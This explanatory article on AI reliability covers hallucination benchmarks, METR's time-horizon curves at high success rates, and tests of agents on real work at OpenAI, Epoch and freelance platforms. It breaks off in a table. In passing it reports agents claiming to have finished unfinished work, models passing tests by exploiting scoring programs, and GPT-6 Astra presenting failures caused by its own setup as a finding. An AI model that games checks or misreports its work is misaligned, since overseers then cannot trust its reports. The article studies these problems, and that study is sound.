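Models have improved a lot on this test since it appeared in November 2025. Only four of 40 models then gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it had 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent "hallucination rate". By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43 and Gemini 4 Argon had 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

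On the original version of the test, 100 questions would turn out roughly as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 50 | 8 | 42 |

Google cut its models' wrong answers by about four-fifths in ten months, nearly all of it because the newer model declined to answer more often. The newer model also gave slightly fewer correct answers than the older one.

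Progress has been uneven across companies and over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still had a rate of 92 percent. The rate fell to 51 percent with the later GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that this did not reduce accuracy. On the new version of the test, the rate rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15 percent on the old questions and 4 percent on the new ones. The firm had corrected some ambiguous and faulty questions, which may account for part of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that the rate depends a lot on which questions the test includes.

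### Whether guessing is a training choice

Models of similar ability guess at very different rates, so a high rate of guessing is probably not built in. On Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59, but Opus guesses on half of the questions it can't answer correctly and Carbon on about a ninth. Both are language models, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. Google's change within a year also suggests this, though the company may have changed many other things at the same time.

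To decline so selectively, models must have some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found such information in models' answers and internal activity. So even if the same process produces both true and false sentences, as Marcus says, a model can learn to tell many of them apart.

Test makers have also begun to change the incentives. Since October, avoiding guesses has counted for 5 percent of the general index and accuracy on the same questions for 10 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). For example, a model might answer half the questions reliably and be right on 30 percent of its guesses about the rest. If it always guesses, it gets 65 percent right and earns 6.5 points toward the index. If it declines to guess, it gets 50 percent right and earns 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. HLE-Diamond,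 a set of 1,000 difficult questions in the same index, still gives no points for declining.

In November the firm also began to count models' confidence when scoring its Decision Index, which ranks models that choose between given options. A confident wrong answer scores lower than a hesitant wrong answer (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Training models to guess less still leaves some false statements, however. About 4 percent of Gemini 4 Argon's full answers are false, which puts it between one and two nines on these questions. Reaching three nines would take a further fortyfold cut in that rate. The model is probably confident in some of the remaining false answers, so declining when unsure would not prevent them.

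The test also covers only short factual questions. An agent can make other kinds of false statements, such as reporting that it has finished a job when it hasn't. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service but not in general assistant work, so progress on factual questions may not carry over to long tasks.

### What declining costs

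A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but nobody would pay for it. Gemini 4 Argon fully answers only about half the questions. On the older version of the test, its share of correct answers was 5 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which suggests that it declined some questions it could have answered.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth one point and declining is worth nothing. Over 100 questions, the models would then earn:

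| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 point | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 points | −108 | 12 | 27 |

Each model is the best choice in one row. Opus gives about seven more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so its extra answers are worth having only when errors do very little harm, such as when a person is looking for ideas and will check them anyway.

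Declining to answer also leaves work for people. If a firm used Argon for 1,000 questions like these, its staff would have to answer about 500 themselves, and about 20 of the 500 answers Argon gave would be wrong. With Opus, staff would have to answer only about 170, but about 170 of the 830 answers Opus gave would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. If errors were serious, staff would have to check all 830.

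When a model declines to answer instead of making an error the user might miss, the user can see that the answer is missing. This helps most in work where a person can easily supply the answer. It doesn't raise the share of the work that AI can do alone, except where people would otherwise have to check everything. To raise that share further, a model has to know more or look things up.

### Answers based on documents

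Many AI products search the web or read a firm's documents before they answer. This helps with rare facts, because the retrieved text may contain a fact that appeared once or never in training. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis still applies to such systems. A model that learned to guess can still do so when the search finds nothing useful.

Error rates can be much lower when the model only has to stick to a document. The company Vectara ranks models by how often they add unsupported statements to summaries. In October 2025 the lowest rates were 0.6 percent for Finix S1-32B, from the Chinese company AntGroup, and 0.7 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Both rates are slightly better than two nines, or 99 percent reliability.

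Professional work usually requires more than a faithful summary. A model can have all the relevant documents and still apply the wrong tax rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models scored 60 to 90 percent on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. These scores reflect errors of every kind, so they don't show how many failures were hallucinations.

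Newer tests separate the two problems better. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test of 120 tasks in which work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. In a test on medical records, an answer likewise fails if any claim in it contradicts the record. This scoring is closer to how a client or patient would judge the work, since one invented fact can make an otherwise excellent document harmful.

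Errors in document work can also take a long time to find. If 0.7 percent of summaries contain an unsupported statement, a firm that produces 1,000 summaries a day would get about seven with such an error. To find them, someone has to compare each summary with the original, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

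## How long a task AI can finish at high reliability

A model that rarely invents facts can still fail at a job with many steps. The main evidence on such jobs is METR's time horizons, which have grown very fast. But the headline figures are for 50 percent success, as Marcus objects. A company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how long a task the agent can finish 99 or 99.9 percent of the time.

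### How METR measures a horizon

In early 2026 METR's test had about 230 tasks, which took people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most were in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates. Each model tries each task several times, and a program marks every try as a pass or a fail.

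METR fits a curve to these results. It gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a chart with the logarithm of task length along the bottom, this is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

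horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is 1/4 of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of it. If β is 0.6, those fractions are about 1/10 and 1/2,100. The 99 percent horizon is therefore much more sensitive to β than the 80 percent horizon.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular 12-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

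### The latest figures

When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models had a horizon of less than an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks in its test set that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By May even the expanded set was too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

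*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year. METR's headline figures are for 50 percent success, so the work-week figure presumably is too.

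Time horizons at 80 percent reliability are much shorter. Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for GPT-5. A later METR analysis covers Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
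| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 |

If a model's 50 percent horizon is 4 to 10 times its 80 percent horizon, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds far shorter 80 percent horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

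The work-week figure also applies mainly to tasks with a checkable result. Newsroom America reported that models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

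METR expects a model's time horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For example, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of 24 minutes, a hundred times shorter, in another field.

### Whether the 99 percent horizon rises in step

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. In the original data, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213 days.

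METR doesn't measure the 99 percent horizon because that would take many more tasks. These tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few broken tasks, or a different choice of method, could also change the estimate a lot.

The similar growth rates are weaker evidence than they look. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the 80 percent horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because the same two numbers, h and β, must describe the whole curve. If a model improves on very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve gets flatter, and the 80 percent horizon can fall.

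Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the 50 percent horizon rose twelvefold and the 80 percent horizon less than fivefold. If METR's formula also held at 99 percent, the 99 percent horizon would have halved over the same period, from 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6.

That is hard to believe. METR changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its calculations between these measurements, so the comparison is rough. The logistic curve also fits short tasks poorly. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, but the curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so fitting even a few of them makes the whole curve flatter.

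METR showed how much results on short tasks affect its horizon estimates by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The changed results were strictly better, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Extrapolating the new curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about four minutes, up from 19 seconds.

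Other results support METR's expectation. METR compared several kinds of curve by leaving out a group of similar tasks, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing group. A version with one value of β for all models made the best predictions. If β is the same for all models, the horizon at each reliability level is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every model, so the horizons all rise together and the growing ratio in the table is mostly noise. This version implies a 99 percent horizon of about two minutes for Opus 4.6.

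There is decent evidence that the 50 and 80 percent horizons rise roughly in step. Expecting the 99 percent horizon to do the same is an extrapolation, and estimates of its length vary widely even for a single model.

### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's correction

In May 2025 Ord proposed a simpler model than METR's, in which an agent's hazard rate is constant throughout a task. This gives the p^N formula, with each minute of human working time counted as a step. The agent then has a half-life, which is equal to its 50 percent horizon.

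Under this model, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/70 of the 50 percent horizon, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by 10. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon, and each extra nine would take about two more years.

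Ord also argued that, even if the hazard isn't constant, a model that is half as likely to fail at every stage of a task has double the horizon at every success rate. Horizons can all rise by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor at every stage.

METR's human testers did not fit the constant-hazard model. They succeeded on about 50 percent of 1.5-hour tasks. Under that model, their success rate would halve with each additional 1.5 hours, falling to 0.4 percent on 12-hour tasks, but it stayed above 20 percent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

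Gus Hamilton later tested the assumption with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ stretches the curve to longer or shorter tasks, and k sets its shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent's hazard 100 minutes into a task is 40 percent of its hazard 10 minutes in. The human figure implies a 22 percent success rate on 12-hour tasks, which matches the human testers' actual rate.

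Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every model Hamilton examined, and it hardly changed as models improved over the years, while λ grew. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The nearly constant k supports METR's expectation, because horizons at all success rates rise by the same factor when only λ changes.

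Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50 percent horizon was excellent but its 80 percent horizon was average. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of its k was close to those for other models. Ord suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to settle the matter.

The hazard can decline even if agents don't get steadier as they work, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half carry a 50 percent chance. The average chance of failing in the first hour is 25.5 percent. Nearly all tries that last ten hours without failing are on the easier tasks, so their average chance of failing in the eleventh hour is about 1 percent, even though the hazard for each task is constant. GPT-5 got a third of tasks right every time and a third wrong every time, which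 suggests that differences between tasks explain at least part of the decline.

### What the two models imply at 99 percent

If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes), its 99 percent horizon under a constant hazard is 720 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 720 × 0.0145, or about 10 minutes. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, the ratio is raised to the power 1/0.6, and the 99 percent horizon falls to 720 × 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 0.62 minutes, or about 37 seconds.

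| Assumption | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon | 99.9 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Declining hazard, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The two assumptions give task lengths that differ by a factor of about 2 at 80 percent reliability, 17 at 99 percent and 78 at 99.9 percent. But for tasks longer than the horizon, the declining hazard gives a higher success rate. The agent would finish a 24-hour task 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under a constant hazard.

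The Weibull curve may be wrong too. Hamilton found that METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but his Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon only a twentieth as long. If the Weibull horizon were 37 seconds, METR's curve would give about 12 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

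There is good reason to distrust the Weibull curve for very short tasks. The curve implies that a person with a 90-minute horizon and a shape parameter of 0.37 has a 99 percent horizon of about 0.06 seconds. But typists get far more than 99 percent of their entries right, and each entry takes them much longer than that. A curve can describe people well on tasks that take hours and still be badly wrong for tasks that take seconds, and the same may be true for AI.

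### Why high-reliability horizons are so uncertain

Even the 50 percent horizon is hard to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and adds that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take people.

Good tasks are expensive to make. Thomas Kwa, an author of METR's original paper, wrote in a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) that METR had already spent over $150,000 and had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of the best models of 2025.

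The shortage of tasks is worse at high success rates. Lijo's rule requires about 300 attempts without a failure to show 99 percent reliability. Each attempt would have to be on a different task of roughly the same length, because repeating one task reveals little about performance on others. METR had about 230 tasks across all lengths.

The human times used to measure task length are another source of error. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. A task labeled as two minutes may really take six. If a model fails it, the failure counts as one on a two-minute task, which lowers the estimated horizon at high success rates.

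These errors affect the trend in time horizons much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data treating human times as uncertain, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

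Flawed tasks matter more as models approach a perfect score. METR's suite includes 66 short tasks from a separate collection. If one of them had a wrong answer key, a perfect model would score 98.5 percent on the collection and appear to miss the 99 percent standard. The same mistake would hardly be noticeable at a 50 percent standard. METR removed flawed tasks in its January update, according to *METR time horizons*.

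Models can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. METR looks for such cases with language models and keyword searches, and several people review the suspicious ones. If a model fails to do 2 tasks in 100 but cheats its way to an undetected pass on one of them, it will appear 99 percent reliable, with a failure rate of 1 percent instead of the true 2 percent.

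Companies could also improve their scores by training on similar tasks, since METR has made the topics public. When METR left out the tasks it had published in full, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of tasks that involve making programs faster or more accurate, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. It may therefore show how much a few tasks can change the estimate, even without cheating.

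Even at 80 percent reliability, researchers disagree about whether METR's time horizons are too long or too short. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on a task of typical difficulty. If half the tasks of that length are easier, with a 99 percent success rate, and half are harder, with a 17 percent success rate, the model's average is 58 percent. METR's own analysis suggests the horizons could be too short, since some reasonable alternatives to its curve would double the 80 percent horizon. A commenter on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* suggests that estimates at 80 percent depend mostly on the assumptions researchers start with.

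Estimates of 99 percent horizons may also be too long because Fithian found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute ones. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail 2.8 percent of 30-minute tasks and 0.2 percent of 2-minute ones. If the two are about equally hard, it would fail close to 2.8 percent of both, and its 99 percent horizon would be less than two minutes instead of ten.

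Some failures may be unrelated to a task's length. For one of its alternative curves, METR assumed that a model fails at least 0.5 percent of the time on any task, however easy, partly because research on human error suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 tries. If a model had a minimum failure rate of 2 percent, perhaps because of unusual cases it always gets wrong, it would have no 99 percent horizon, however long its 50 percent horizon grew. Such a minimum failure rate is the clearest way METR's expectation could turn out wrong.

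### From a rising horizon to unattended work

Even if the 99 percent horizon rises in step with the 50 percent horizon, it may still be too short for what a company needs. Suppose a company wants an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours to do one-hour tasks unattended. The agent would finish 98 percent of them under a constant hazard, and 93 percent with a shape of 0.6.

If the company requires 99 percent reliability, the 99 percent horizon has to reach one hour. Under a constant hazard, it is now 35 minutes, which leaves 0.8 doublings. With a shape parameter of 0.6, it is about two minutes, which leaves 4.9. The table converts these doublings into time at 3.6 months each and adds the figures for 99.9 percent.

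| Assumption | To reach 99 percent | To reach 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.8 doublings, 3 months | 4.1 doublings, 15 months |
| Declining hazard, shape 0.6 | 4.9 doublings, 17 months | 10.4 doublings, 37 months |

If the trend holds, a model should be able to do one-hour software tasks with 99.9% reliability sometime between early 2028 and the end of 2029. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the slower case would take about six years.

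By the same arithmetic, each added nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) on a task of fixed length takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon under a constant hazard, or 12 months at the current rate. With a shape parameter of 0.6, it takes 5.5 doublings, or 20 months. Karpathy's team at Tesla needed 20 to 30 months per nine. METR's headline figure can therefore grow fast while reliability improves at close to the pace that made driverless cars seem slow.

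Uncertainty about the current length of the 99 percent horizon also matters less when the horizon is growing fast. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 20 are 4.3 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* likewise says that its tenfold correction changes forecasts by no more than about a year. This argument doesn't hold if the doublings slow down, or if a minimum failure rate keeps the 99 percent horizon from rising at all.

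All these figures count a task as finished when it passes an automatic test. Agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole, because code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 99 percent reliability might still produce unusable work on much more than 1 percent of one-hour tasks.

A company may also not need 99 percent reliability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, instead of using a fixed success rate. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the length of task that models complete 50 percent of the time doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The analysis suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that models will match people's reliability on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

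The crossing point moves so fast partly because success rates for people and models fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way. Small errors in the data have the same effect, so the estimated date is uncertain.

METR's testers were also a lenient standard. With a 50 percent success rate on 1.5-hour tasks and a shape parameter of 0.37, they would finish only about 55 percent of one-hour tasks. They had little background on the tasks and worked against the clock. An unattended agent would have to replace an employee who knows the project and can ask a colleague for help, and who would probably do much better than the testers.

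## How reliable AI is in real work

METR's tasks come with a program that grades the result, but few jobs do. Several organizations have recently tested AI on work that people needed done, and it performed much worse than it does on benchmarks.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand many of their tasks to coding agents. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the agents finish these tasks without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

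| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

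Even the 79 percent is below one nine of reliability (90 percent), and it doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed problems. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, while a missed problem could waste days of expensive computing.

OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily anyway. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and people tend to offer more in such questions than they would actually give up. But the result supports the view that AI can be very useful long before it can work unsupervised. Researchers also complained about the agents' poor research judgment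 and about "AI slop".

### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI had published an earlier report with the same main title in September, which gave more detail on its method then. An AI agent read the records of the work and classified each task as a success or a failure. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent.

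An AI judge may also accept an agent's incorrect report that it has finished. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its figures can't be combined with the September ones.

According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the low success rates on much shorter tasks, because the definition allows a person to direct the intern.

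Counting every intervention as a failure may make agents look worse than they are. A researcher who sees an agent going in an odd direction may correct it after five minutes, even though the agent would have corrected itself after ten.

### What the trend means

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed on 60 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of difficult ones. If routine tasks rose from 26 percent of all tasks in March to 72 percent in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

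The bias could also go the other way. People who find that agents can do more will give them harder work. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. To measure the agents' improvement alone, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same tasks.

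Even if the whole improvement is real, forecasts of reliability depend on how one extrapolates it. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the failure rate fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, a relative drop of 30 percent. If it keeps falling by 30 percent every seven months, agents will reach 90 percent success on these tasks in a little under three years and 99 percent in about six and a half.

But progress can also be measured by the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, which rose almost threefold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will reach 90 percent success in about 16 months and 99 percent in about 32. METR's curve also uses odds, so someone who trusts it should prefer this faster projection, though seven months of data can't show which projection is right.

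The table gives rough estimates of time horizons, made by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month. The estimates treat tasks in the two ranges as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved, because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. The estimate of the 80 percent horizon is uncertain, since it extrapolates from tasks of two hours or more to tasks a tenth as long. Still, it is a reason not to assume that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50 percent horizon.

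### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that popular charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the company's description of the model.

He estimates that on September 1 the best AI model had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. His central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table, although the methods differ.

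Those ratios compare the best model available anywhere with the models in use at two companies. When Naam matches each company's data to the benchmark horizon expected for its own model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than in either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart.

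One of the three objections Naam discusses is that he may have used the wrong index. He estimates METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and any error in the conversion changes his ratios. But METR's direct measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes, which is still roughly six times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. So the size of the gap depends on the index, but the index doesn't account for the whole gap.

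The ratios of 33 and 41 would remain even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which could make its internal horizon much longer than theirs. A better model at Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's agents do worse at OpenAI than their own benchmark scores suggest.

Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticizes it for this. The company does report that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The figure measures Claude's share of all the work, not how often it succeeds, and is partly based on Claude's own ratings.

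The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix or to find data that don't exist. If 15 percent of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If the agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, this cuts its 80 percent horizon by about three quarters. If 20 percent are impossible, it has no 80 percent horizon, however good it is.

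A fair comparison of AI agents with people requires knowing how often people succeed at the same tasks. If skilled researchers finish only 85 percent of them, an agent that finishes 80 percent is nearly as reliable.

The two scales also measure human time differently. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR times people who know the field but have no background on the particular task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, the same task will be shorter on OpenAI's scale. A job that takes an insider 20 minutes and a newcomer an hour would account for a threefold difference between the scales.

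These effects multiply, so a factor of four from impossible tasks and a factor of three from human times would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 3. Nobody has measured either factor for these data, so Naam's exact ratios deserve little weight. The evidence better supports his broader point that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand over an ordinary three-hour task and expect it to be finished.

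### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so their figures are weak evidence about the tasks they keep for themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, took a broader sample of its own regular work, from data analysis and coding to graphic design and planning research projects.

The project grew out of an experiment in February, when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. The AI failed at every task he gave it, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

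*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version, which tested six models on five categories of work. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against a rubric of requirements it would expect a human employee's work to meet. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

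In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the newer models also fell short in November, when none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of ability.

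The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more dangerous mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the report could easily have believed it, since weak models do often fail to answer. A reviewer would have had to check the experiment's setup to catch the mistake.

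Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so it would be wrong to conclude that 65 percent of Epoch's work is automated. For example, the models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into workable experiments.

Rapid change could also follow a score of 65 percent. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the AI meets each independently with the same probability. At 65 percent per requirement, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 tries. At 90 percent it meets them all 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Most of the gain in finished work comes above 90 percent, so a firm might see almost no automation for years and then a lot quickly. Real requirements aren't independent, which would make the change more gradual.

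Epoch has already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the institute has partly automated that step. Removing it makes the test a better measure of what AI still can't do, but also lowers the average score. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, models could keep failing the test while they take over more of the work.

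The employee standard is also demanding. Organizations often revise good employees' work, and a chart that needs two corrections may still save its designer an hour. Hong and colleagues accept that the models' output can be helpful, but a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

### Freelance projects and other paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers work that clients have paid freelancers to do, including architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a client would plausibly accept it.

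| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index appeared | 2.5% |
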